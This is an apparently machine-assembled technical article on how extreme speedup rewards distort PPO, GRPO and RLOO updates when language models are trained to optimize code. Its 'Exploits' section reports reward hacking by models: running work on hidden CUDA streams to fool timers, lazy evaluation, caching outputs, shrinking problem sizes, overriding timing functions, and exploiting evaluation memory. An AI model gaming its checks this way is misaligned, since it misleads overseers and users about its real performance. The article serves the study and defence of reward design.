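# Outlier speedup rewards in reinforcement learning for code optimization

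## Speedup as a training reward, and where extreme values come from

Code optimization means rewriting a program so that it does the same work in less time. Researchers now train large language models to do this, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a test harness scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. Scoring programs only for correctness does not reliably make them fast. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of optimization in whole code repositories, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that human experts did. Researchers therefore include running time in the score, usually as a ratio.

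### From two timings to a reward

A training task starts from a reference program that is correct but may be slow. The model writes a replacement. The harness runs both on the same inputs and compares their outputs, and a replacement with wrong outputs usually gets a reward of zero. If the outputs match, the harness times both programs and computes the speedup

$$s = \frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

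so that 2× means twice as fast, 1× means no change and 0.5× means half as fast. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, use this ratio to train a model that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics processor. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them.) *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to ordinary C++ programs: zero for an incorrect output, otherwise the speedup.

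The speedup ratio is always positive but has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as the new program's time goes to zero. If the reference program takes 10 seconds, cutting the time to 5 seconds saves 5 seconds and scores 2×. Cutting it from 1 second to 0.1 saves only another 0.9 seconds but raises the score from 10× to 100×. Slowdowns all score between 0 and 1, so a program that takes 100 seconds scores 0.1×, which is hardly worse as a reward than the 0.5× for one that takes 20 seconds.

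A small example from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a legitimate rewrite can produce an extreme speedup. The slow program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and the fast one computes N(N+1)/2. The loop's running time grows with N and the formula's does not, so the same edit could score 10× or 10,000× depending on which N the test uses.

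Most reinforcement learning on code has instead used a pass/fail reward: 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A grading mistake can then change a reward by at most 1, and a success can score at most 1 more than a failure. If the reward is the raw speedup, neither difference has an upper limit. Chambon and colleagues report that simply adding execution time to the reward often fails because noise, sparse rewards and instability in the training algorithm overwhelm the signal, and that the resulting programs are barely faster and can be wrong more often.

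### How training uses the score

To the training algorithm the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over programs $y$ for a given task $x$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. A policy gradient method samples programs from the model and moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient inside the brackets points toward weights that make program $y$ more likely. The number in front of it, the advantage $A(y)$, sets how hard to push, and a negative advantage pushes the other way. In its simplest form the advantage is the reward minus a baseline,

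$$A(y) = r(y) - b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ estimates what the model normally scores on that task. The methods in common use differ mainly in where they get the baseline and in whether they rescale the result.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward, and takes the prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far a single update can move the model. Write $\rho$ for the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. PPO then maximizes

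$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip holds $\rho$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1, so that pushing a good output's probability up beyond that range gains nothing further. The clip acts on probabilities. It puts no limit on the advantage itself. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, train a kernel-writing model with PPO and a critic.

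GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, does without the critic. The model writes a group of $G$ programs for the same task, and the algorithm measures how far each reward lies from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Li and colleagues use this form with PPO's clip. The standard deviation can have either $G$ or $G-1$ in its denominator, and the difference is small for large groups. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, uses $G$.

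The leave-one-out baseline, known as RLOO, compares each program with the average of the others in its group and stops there:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

*Prism-GRPO* (2026), which applies RLOO to robot control, notes that dividing by the standard deviation preserves the order of the rewards but largely cancels their scale. RLOO omits this division, so a reward a hundred times larger stays a hundred times larger in the update.

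One more term comes from probability theory. A reward $R$ is heavy-tailed if no exponential bound holds for its extreme values, that is, if

$$\sup_{t}\; e^{\lambda t}\,P(R>t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

Suppose one program in ten has a speedup above 10×. If the tail is exponential, about one in ten billion exceeds 100×. If the tail is heavy and falls off as $1/t$, one in a hundred does. No finite batch of timings can prove that a distribution is heavy-tailed, and on a real machine startup time puts a floor under $t_{\text{new}}$, which bounds the speedup over any given baseline. In practice, people use "heavy-tailed" loosely for batches in which a few values are much larger than the rest.

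### How skewed the speedups are

KernelBench is the usual benchmark. Each of its 250 tasks requires the model to write a correct and faster GPU version of a reference program in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer might fuse into one kernel, and Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures.

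Li and colleagues report that CUDA-L1's programs achieve a mean speedup of 3.12× over the KernelBench references on an A100 graphics processor. The median is 1.42×, with a quarter of the tasks at 1.17× or less and three quarters at 2.25× or less. The mean is well above the speedup on most tasks, partly because one program reaches the maximum of 120×. Without that program, the mean would be roughly 2.65×.

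On the newer H100 processor, the same programs have a higher mean speedup (3.85×) but a lower median (1.32×) than on the A100. The higher mean is due to one of the 250 tasks, which reached 368×. Without the top value from each processor's results, the H100 mean is about 2.39×, below the A100's 2.65×.

These figures describe the best program for each task at the end of training, not the rewards given during training. Dai and colleagues also point out that CUDA-L1 trained and tested on the same KernelBench tasks, so the programs came from a long search on exactly these problems. Training samples include failures, ordinary attempts and exploits that the team later removed. Models with no training for the task give a rough idea of the starting point. DeepSeek-R1, one of Li and colleagues' comparison models, produced correct programs for 179 of the 250 tasks and beat the reference by more than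 1% on only 18. Its median speedup was 0.75× and its best was 14.4×.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* plots the rewards of programs sampled from a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) before training. A program that is merely correct gets about 1, and the few that are meaningfully faster get much more. The rewards are therefore skewed before training begins, though the degree of skew will depend on the model and the tasks. For GPU kernels, Dai and colleagues observed that raw speedup as a reward is prone to outliers and favours easy kernels, since some operations leave far more room for improvement than others.

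### Real gains

Some extreme speedups are genuine. Task 12 in KernelBench's Level 1 multiplies a diagonal matrix by a dense one. The reference receives the diagonal as a list of N numbers, builds the full N-by-N matrix, and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. With N at 4096, almost all of that arithmetic is multiplication by zero. DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) shows the replacement, a single line that multiplies each row of the dense matrix by the matching diagonal entry. For a dense matrix with M columns, this cuts the work from the order of N²M operations to NM, and the program ran 64× faster. The two computations are algebraically the same, so the answer is right for every input.

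Yet researchers disagree on how to count it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), a paper from Sakana AI, presents a 51× kernel for this task as an example of exploitation because the reference ignores an obvious shortcut that PyTorch offers. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, since beating a needlessly slow program is weak evidence of skill with GPUs. But the new program does the required work faster, and a user with that reference in their code would get the full benefit.

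CUDA-L1's 120× record is harder to classify, because the winning program's output is correct but it skips everything the task was presumably meant to test. In the code in DeepReinforce's post, the reference program runs a three-dimensional convolution, normalizes the result, takes the smaller of each value and zero, and then clamps everything to the range from 0 to 1. Taking the minimum leaves no value above zero, and the clamp then raises any negative values to zero, so the output is always zero. The winning program checks for this setting and returns a block of zeros prepared in advance. It keeps the full computation as a fallback for other settings.

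Lange and colleagues also list this task as compromised, along with a similar one that takes a softmax over a single element. That softmax always equals 1, and a kernel that hard-codes the 1 scores 124×. When they dropped all the tasks they considered compromised, their own system's average speedup on Levels 1 and 2 fell by more than half, from 3.13× to 1.49×.

### Timing noise

A speedup can also be large because a clock reading was off. Shypula and colleagues, who built a dataset of program edits called PIE, measured this directly. They took 500 pairs of identical programs and timed them with Hyperfine, a tool made for careful benchmarking. Every ratio should have been 1. The mean was 1.12×, the standard deviation was 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. (Later work sometimes quotes the 1.91× without the qualifier, as Chambon and colleagues do, which makes the typical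 error look much bigger than it was.)

Part of the mean speedup's excess over 1 comes from averaging ratios. If noise makes a program look twice as fast in one measurement and half as fast in the next, the two speedups average 1.25, so the mean rises even when the errors are balanced. Repeated sampling also makes an unusually high reading more likely. In a group of 16 equally fast programs with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a reading in the top 5% of the error distribution is about 56%.

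An error of 1.91× is tiny next to 120×, but it is larger than CUDA-L1's median gain of 1.42×. Although the 1.91× and 1.42× figures come from different hardware and different kinds of program, the comparison suggests that noise can exceed the real improvements a model is supposed to learn from.

Short programs are the most exposed to timing noise. The competitive-programming tests that Chambon and colleagues started from run for 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few tens of milliseconds can decide which program looks faster. When they reran unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. KernelBench had the same weakness. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's account of a later revision of its benchmark, describes dozens of tasks that ran in microseconds on an H100,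 where the overhead of launching a kernel can far exceed the computation time.

Longer measurement reduces false speedups but doesn't eliminate them. Li and colleagues reserved a whole GPU for each evaluation and spent 30 minutes on each candidate. They still occasionally saw large false speedups, which they attributed to "GPU turbulence", so they rechecked suspicious results on a second GPU.

### Exploits

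An exploit produces a high speedup score without doing the required work faster. The catalogue of exploits in Li and colleagues' paper is useful because each one targets a different part of the procedure.

The most productive exploit targeted the timer. A GPU can process several queues of operations at once, which CUDA calls streams, and KernelBench's timer recorded its start and stop times on the main stream. CUDA-L1 learned to write programs that created extra streams and ran the computation there, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18× even though the computation ran no faster.

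In lazy evaluation, the program returns an object that looks like a matrix but holds only the two inputs and delays multiplying them until its values are read. The timer stops before the correctness check reads those values, so the multiplication isn't timed, but the check still finds the right answer. Users on GitHub caught this exploit after the team missed it. DeepReinforce's July 2025 post describes only the other kinds of exploit, even though the team already had a dedicated detection system running.

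Other programs shrank the problem by reducing sizes that the KernelBench task fixes, such as the number of inputs in a batch or the dimensions of a matrix. Still others cached their output under the input's memory address and returned it whenever that address came up again. If the input has changed, the cached output is wrong and should fail the correctness check. But the check tolerates small numerical differences, and in a few cases the old output was close enough to pass.

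Caching can produce speedups far beyond anything in CUDA-L1's results. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes coding agents that optimized a component of large language models and sometimes reported speedups of more than 1000×. The benchmark reused the same memory pointers across timing runs, so after the first run a kernel could return its stored output and still pass the correctness checks. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world GPU kernels, 134 submissions replaced the timing function with one that returned artificially low times. This kind of exploit can produce any speedup, even for a slow program, because the hardware no longer sets a lower limit on $t_{\text{new}}$.

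Most exploits in that benchmark were less extreme. The checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 submissions, computed in lower numerical precision than the task required and converted the result back at the end. Half-precision arithmetic is faster, but only by a modest factor, so such a kernel would tend to score about the same as a decent legitimate optimization. Some other exploits produce no outlier at all. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes models that write a CUDA kernel, never call it, and run a standard PyTorch operation instead. If the reference uses the same operation, the speedup is about 1×.

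The best-known public case involved no training. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that used existing language models to propose kernels, kept the fastest and prompted the models to improve those. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381× for one normalization operation and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices, compared with a median of 1.34× over all 250 KernelBench tasks. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the gains.

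Within days, Sakana issued an explanation, quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that in a number of cases let the system avoid the correctness check. The company said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologized, and promised a revision. It had already discarded some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes what may be the same kind of flaw, in which the evaluation code reads the new kernel's output from the memory region where the reference has just left the correct answer, so a kernel that does nothing passes.

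For Level 1, Lange and colleagues had reported in February a median speedup of 1.13×, with 63 of 100 kernels at least as fast as PyTorch. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports that when the released kernels were timed again, the median was 0.82×, meaning that the typical kernel was slower than the code it replaced, and only 22 tasks showed a real gain. When the researchers closed the hole and reran the method, it sped up 49 tasks and the median speedup was 1.10×, so the method did work to a degree. But selecting for measured speed had been enough to fill the archive with programs that exploited the harness, before anyone trained a model on that signal.

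### Telling the sources apart

In these cases, no cutoff on speedup would reject every false result and keep every real one. CUDA-L1's extra streams gave an apparent 18× speedup, its diagonal-matrix program a real 64×, and the caching agents a false 1000×. Any cutoff low enough to reject the 18× result would also reject the best real result, at 64×. Near 2×, a speedup can come from a lucky timing, a drop in precision or a well-written kernel.

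Separating them requires information from outside the ratio: the program's code, a second timing on another machine, or an estimate of the least work the task requires. Even that may not be enough, as the dispute over the diagonal matrix shows. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after every available automated check, on the grounds that new exploits keep appearing and are often harder to detect than the old ones.

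A training algorithm does not inspect programs this way. The reward $r_i$ is the only term in the GRPO and RLOO formulas that depends on what the program did, and PPO's critic only predicts that reward. Suppose one program in a group scores 64× because it skips four thousand useless multiplications per entry. If a program that returned a stored answer had scored 64× in its place, it would have received the same advantage, and the update would have reinforced it just as strongly.

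## How one extreme reward changes a PPO or GRPO update

How strongly an update reinforces such a program depends on the other rewards in the group and on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. In a made-up example, a model writes eight kernels for one task, all eight pass the correctness check, and the harness measures speedups of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 100×. The first seven speedups are real, and the last comes from a timing exploit. A clean group, used for comparison, has the same seven kernels and an ordinary eighth one at 1.2×.

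### GRPO limits the outlier and flattens the rest

The exploit raises the group's mean speedup to 13.5×, although seven of the eight kernels are below 2×, and it raises the population standard deviation from 0.24 to 32.7. GRPO's formula then gives these advantages:

| Kernel | Clean group | Group with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8× | −1.43 | −0.388 |
| 0.9× | −1.02 | −0.385 |
| 1.0× | −0.61 | −0.382 |
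| 1.1× | −0.20 | −0.379 |
| 1.2× | +0.20 | −0.376 |
| 1.4× | +1.02 | −0.370 |
| 1.6× | +1.84 | −0.364 |
| Eighth kernel (1.2× or 100×) | +0.20 | +2.646 |

In the clean group, the update makes the 1.6× kernel more likely and the 0.8× kernel less likely. With the exploit present, it makes both less likely, penalizing the 1.6× kernel 94% as strongly as the 0.8× kernel. The gap between their advantages, which trains the model to prefer the kernel that is twice as fast, shrinks from 3.27 to 0.024.

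The 1.6× kernel's advantage turns negative as soon as the group mean passes 1.6, which happens when the eighth kernel exceeds 4.8×, far below 100×. A genuine 5× improvement would therefore have the same effect. Favouring the eighth kernel would then be correct, but the model would still learn less about the other seven.

The exploit also weakens the correctness signal. Suppose the 0.8× kernel had failed its tests and received a reward of zero. In the clean group, its advantage would be −2.35, which strongly discourages broken code. In the group with the exploit, its advantage would be −0.41, close to the −0.36 for the correct kernel at 1.6×.

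Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove the general result as Proposition 2.1. (Their paper introduces RoVR-GSPO, a group-based training method designed to withstand outliers.) Take any group of $G$ rewards with mean $\bar R$ and population standard deviation $s$, and add $\Delta$ to one of them, $R_j$. The mean moves by $\Delta/G$, and the variance becomes

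$$s_\Delta^2 = s^2 + 2\,(R_j-\bar R)\,\frac{\Delta}{G} + (G-1)\left(\frac{\Delta}{G}\right)^2.$$

For large positive $\Delta$ the last term dominates, so $s_\Delta$ is close to $\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The outlier then lies about $\Delta(G-1)/G$ above the new mean, and every other reward lies about $\Delta/G$ below it. Dividing by $s_\Delta$ gives

$$A_j \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} \quad (i\neq j).$$

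With eight kernels these limits are 2.646 and −0.378, and the values in the table are already very close to them. The gap between two honest kernels $i$ and $k$ is $(R_i-R_k)/s_\Delta$. The gap goes to zero as the outlier grows, because $s_\Delta$ grows in proportion to the outlier and $R_i-R_k$ doesn't depend on it.

The value $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also a ceiling for every finite reward. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, and their squares always sum to $G$, because the algorithm has divided by the standard deviation. If the outlier's advantage is $a$, the others must sum to $-a$. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at $-a/(G-1)$ each, which makes a total of $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

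$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The outlier reaches the maximum only if all the others are equal, so the closer it gets, the less the others can differ. In the clean group, differences between ordinary kernels account for the whole sum of squares, 8, but in the group with the exploit, differences among the seven ordinary kernels account for less than 0.0005 of it.

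A GRPO advantage is bounded even when the reward has no upper limit. If the exploit's measured speedup were 10× instead of 100×, its advantage would be 2.637, and at 1,000× it would be 2.646. A larger exploit reward mainly shrinks the gap between the advantages of the 0.8× and 1.6× kernels, from 0.27 with a 10× exploit to 0.024 at 100× and 0.0024 at 1,000×.

The ceiling depends on the group size and on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write CUDA kernels with GRPO, samples 16 responses per task, so no advantage can exceed 3.87. If the standard deviation has $G-1$ in its denominator, the ceiling is $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or 3.75 for 16 samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that with two samples, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so the size of the reward gap has no effect.

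Dividing by the standard deviation limits the advantage of an extreme reward, but it also inflates trivial differences. Suppose seven kernels measure exactly 1.00× and the eighth measures 1.03× because of a small timing error. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.646, the same as the exploit.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this inflation can make training collapse. Wang trained agents on a text-based household game and added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the extra reward supplied most of the remaining differences, and normalization scaled them up to full-size advantages. Training collapsed at every coefficient Wang tried for the extra reward, over a tenfold range. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of runs without the extra reward. A kernel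 task on which the model has run out of real improvements could produce similar groups, with timing noise in place of the prediction reward, although Wang did not test that.

Li, Tian and colleagues measured the loss of contrast on real training data. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers to mathematics problems, scored by a reward model, and shifted one reward in each group by up to 16 standard deviations of the whole reward stream. At the largest shift, ordinary normalization kept 3.6% of the contrast among the untouched answers. Its divisor rose 27.4-fold, compared with the increase of about 27-fold that the formula above predicts for a typical group. At a shift of 4 standard deviations, 14.5% of the contrast remained. The test recomputed advantages from saved rewards and did not retrain a model, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how much worse the trained model would be.

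The harm to training depends on how often outliers occur. One flattened group wastes one task's samples for one step, and the next group for that task may contain no outlier. If exploits occur independently and one program in a hundred is an exploit, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one. At 32.8%, the rate at which CUDA-L1's programs used extra streams to get falsely short timings, 96% of groups would.

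Reinforcement also makes the exploit more common. When $k$ programs in a group of $G$ score the same very large value, each gets an advantage near $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of eight, that is 2.65 for a lone exploit, 1.73 for each of two and 1 for each of four. Each exploit's advantage shrinks, but their total grows from 2.65 to 4 by the time half the group uses the exploit. Throughout, the kernels without the exploit get nearly identical advantages. Once all eight programs exploit the timer, their advantages differ clearly again, but the differences now separate better exploits from worse ones.

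### The leave-one-out baseline keeps the outlier's full size

RLOO computes each kernel's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven from its own reward. For the exploit, that average is 1.14, so its advantage is +98.9. For the 1.6× kernel, that average includes the exploit and is 15.2, so its advantage is −13.6. The 0.8× kernel's advantage is −14.5.

Under RLOO, the advantages of those two honest kernels still differ by 0.91, exactly as they would in the clean group. But the outlier also lowers every honest kernel's advantage by about 14, which is much larger than that difference.

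Within a single group, in fact, RLOO and GRPO push the model in the same direction. The leave-one-out formula rearranges to

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

which is GRPO's numerator times a constant. In the group with the exploit, every RLOO advantage is 37.4 times the GRPO one. In the clean group it is 0.28 times. The two methods disagree only about how much this task should count against the other tasks in the batch.

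RLOO and GRPO give the group with the exploit very different weights, measured roughly by the sum of absolute advantages in each group. Under RLOO, the sum is 197.7 for the group with the exploit and 1.83 for the clean group, so the exploit's group has as much weight as 108 clean groups. Under GRPO, the sums are 5.3 and 6.5, so the exploit's group has slightly less weight than a clean one.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect of division for pass/fail rewards. Prompts with widely varying rewards contribute smaller advantages than prompts with consistent rewards, which steadies training but biases it according to difficulty. The paper also describes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but skips the division. On the eight kernels, Dr. GRPO would give the exploit an advantage of +86.5 and the 1.6× kernel −11.9, so it exposes the batch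 to outliers in the same way as RLOO.

Some teams that train models to write kernels skip the division. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a dataset and training system for AMD graphics processors, describes skipping it as critical because this keeps the advantages from collapsing when successes are rare. Outliers pose little risk to this approach if the reward has a modest maximum, but if the reward is the raw speedup, the weight of each task depends on its largest measurement.

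### Normalizing over the whole batch

A third option is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch of 32 tasks with eight kernels each, where only one group contains the exploit, that standard deviation would be 5.78, compared with 0.24 without the exploit.

The exploit now gets an advantage of about +15. In the other 31 tasks, which had nothing to do with the exploit, the advantage gap between the 0.8× and 1.6× kernels falls by 96% for that step, from 3.27 to 0.14. GRPO's normalization within each group would have confined this drop to the task with the exploit.

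Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number also leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Here each advantage is the Dr. GRPO advantage divided by 5.78, which makes the update smaller but keeps each task's share of it the same. The exploit therefore dominates the update as much as it does without the division.

The cap on advantages also rises with the number of values the algorithm normalizes together. For 256 kernels it is about 16. In an example from Wang, agents trained in groups of four, which would cap advantages at 1.5, but Wang recorded values between about 7 and 9. This happened because the software was normalizing over every step of every attempt, a pool of up to 200 values, for which the cap is about 14.

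### PPO's critic absorbs the shock one update late

PPO takes its baseline from the critic, which makes its prediction before the harness measures anything. Suppose the critic has learned to predict 1.15 for this task, the mean of the clean group. If we treat each program as a single action for now, the exploit gets an advantage of +98.85, the 1.6× kernel +0.45 and the 0.8× kernel −0.35. The legitimate kernels' advantages have the right signs and differ by as much as their rewards do, because the exploit's reward is not used to compute them.

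But the critic then trains on the same results. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, use a squared-error loss,

$$L^{V} = (V(s) - R)^2,$$

where $V(s)$ is the prediction and $R$ the return it should have predicted. The exploit's squared error is about 9,771. The other seven kernels' squared errors add up to 0.48. Since the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error itself, nearly all of the critic's correction for this task comes from one program.

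Squared error is smallest at the mean, so a critic that fitted this group completely would predict 13.5. The next 1.6× kernel the model wrote for the task would then have an advantage of −11.9. Even if the critic moved only a tenth of the way, to about 2.4, that kernel's advantage would be negative. The outlier shifts the baseline immediately in GRPO and RLOO, and can do the same in PPO one update later. PPO's baseline then stays high until ordinary results bring the critic's prediction down. Because the critic is one network for all tasks, its predictions for similar tasks may also rise.

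The critic can fail even without outliers. Dai and colleagues, whose main reward never exceeds 3, trained the critic on saved attempts before starting PPO. When they skipped this step, the critic failed to learn useful predictions, the agent's attempts grew very long, and training eventually collapsed.

So far each program has had a single advantage, but a language model writes a program as a sequence of tokens (word fragments or symbols), and PPO and GRPO differ in how they assign credit along that sequence. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so in the example every token of the exploit gets +2.65, including its comments and import statements. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) argues against this in long kernel-writing sessions, where failed early attempts, useful diagnostic steps and the final repair all receive the same credit.

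PPO usually relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the surprise at each token. Write $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction after the task and the tokens written so far. With no discounting of later rewards, the surprise and the advantage are

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the program is finished. If the critic predicts 1.15 at every token, the only nonzero temporal-difference error is at the last token, where it is 98.85. A token $l$ places earlier gets an advantage of $\lambda^l$ times that. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 50 places from the end gets 7.6 and one 100 places from the end gets 0.59. Even 0.59 is more than the 0.45 that the last token of the 1.6× kernel gets.

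Almost none of the credit from the final reward reaches tokens more than a few hundred positions before the end of the program. If the line that causes the false timing comes early in a long program, the first update barely changes its probability and mostly reinforces whatever the program ends with. The line gets credit in later updates, through the critic. As the critic learns that programs containing that line receive enormous rewards, its prediction starts to jump where the line appears. That jump is a positive prediction error $\delta_t$, so later updates reinforce the tokens that caused it.

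Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this decay hurts PPO on mathematics problems with long written reasoning because the early tokens get no signal. They recommend keeping $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy but training the critic with $\lambda = 1$. *VAPO* (2025) also trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and sets the policy's $\lambda$ separately. Both papers deal with tasks graded right or wrong by a rule, where the largest possible error is small. With raw speedups, $\lambda = 1$ would still train the critic faster, but it would also set the critic's target to 100 at every token of the exploit, whereas with $\lambda = 0.95$ the target is 100 only at the end and about 8.8 fifty tokens earlier.

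Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages again before the update. The pseudocode in *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the mini-batch mean from each advantage and divides by the mini-batch standard deviation. This brings back the problem of batch-wide normalization, even when the critic's predictions are good. The table below compares the methods on the imagined batch of 32 tasks, with one advantage per program. The last two columns give the gap in advantage between a 1.6× kernel and a 0.8× one.

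| Method | Exploit | 1.6× kernel, same task | Gap, same task | Gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.36 | 0.024 | 3.27 |
| RLOO | +98.9 | −13.6 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | +15.0 | −2.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PPO, critic at 1.15 | +98.9 | +0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PPO, critic at 1.15, normalized over the batch | +16.0 | +0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The rows have different scales, and a team would tune the learning rate for each, so it makes more sense to compare each gap with the exploit's advantage in the same row. The gaps in other tasks are as large as that advantage only under GRPO.

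### What the ratio clip does

PPO's best-known safeguard is the clip on the probability ratio $\rho$, and it is easy to mistake for a cap on rewards. It doesn't limit the advantage, and on the first step after sampling it doesn't act at all. At that point the model being updated is still the one that wrote the programs, so $\rho = 1$ for every token. That lies inside the clip's range, and the gradient is

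$$A\,\nabla_\theta \rho = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

which is the plain policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there. Huang and colleagues checked the consequence by experiment. They set PPO to take one step per batch, matched its other settings to those of A2C, an older algorithm with no clip, and trained both to balance a pole on a cart. The two runs produced the same network weights.

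This applies directly to at least one kernel-writing system. Dai and colleagues used a batch of 1,024 and a mini-batch of the same size, so with a single pass over the data every update is a first step. The ratio would then differ from 1 only because of small numerical differences between the software that samples programs and the software that trains on them. (Those differences are not always harmless. Dai and colleagues blame them for wildly varying ratios on very improbable tokens, which made their early runs collapse.)

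The clip matters when a team reuses the same samples for several steps. Once an update has raised a token's probability by more than the allowed fraction, typically 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up. The limit is the same whether the advantage is 0.45 or 98.85, so the clip does restrain an outlier in this situation. A larger advantage gets the token to the limit sooner and can carry it past the limit in one step. The clip then removes the push but doesn't reverse the change. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) concludes that clipping can fail to keep the ratios of new to old probabilities within bounds. Clipping is still valuable for repeated steps. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO scored 0.82 on average with a 20% clip and −0.39 with no clip or penalty, on a scale where 0 is a random policy.

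*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) tested how the safeguards affect outliers on eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers split the gradient into the advantage and everything else. On the first step after sampling, the heavy tails came only from the advantages and disappeared when the advantages were divided out. In later steps the probability ratios also became heavy-tailed. PPO's clips reduced this but did not affect the outliers among the advantages. When the researchers cut off extreme advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

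The study's outliers were mostly negative and seemed to come from a critic that overrated poor actions, whereas a speedup outlier is positive and comes from the harness. The study is therefore good evidence about which part of PPO the clip controls, but weaker evidence about what capping large speedups would do.

Many implementations also clip the critic's loss. In the version Garg and colleagues describe, once a prediction has moved more than $\varepsilon$ toward its target since the batch began, that sample stops moving it further. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if the critic predicts 1.15 for a sample whose return is 100, that sample would stop raising the prediction at about 1.35. Like the ratio clip, this clip has no effect on the first step, which can overshoot. But over repeated steps it slows the critic's movement toward an extreme return, which the ratio clip cannot do.

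### Gradient-norm clipping and Adam

After computing the gradient for a whole batch, most implementations limit its norm. If $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a threshold $c$, they multiply the entire gradient by $c/\lVert g\rVert$. Huang and colleagues' pseudocode sets $c$ to 0.5. This prevents one batch from moving the weights too far, which protects against a 100× reward under RLOO or PPO.

Gradient clipping scales the whole batch gradient by one factor, so it doesn't change the gradient's composition. If we assume for simplicity that every program's own gradient has the same length and that they all point in unrelated directions, the exploit in the earlier batch of 32 tasks under RLOO makes the batch gradient about 24 times longer than usual. If the threshold is near the usual length, clipping shrinks everything by a factor of 24, and the 31 clean tasks contribute about 4% of what they normally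 would. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation caused the same reduction, because both operations divide the whole batch by a number that the exploit has inflated.

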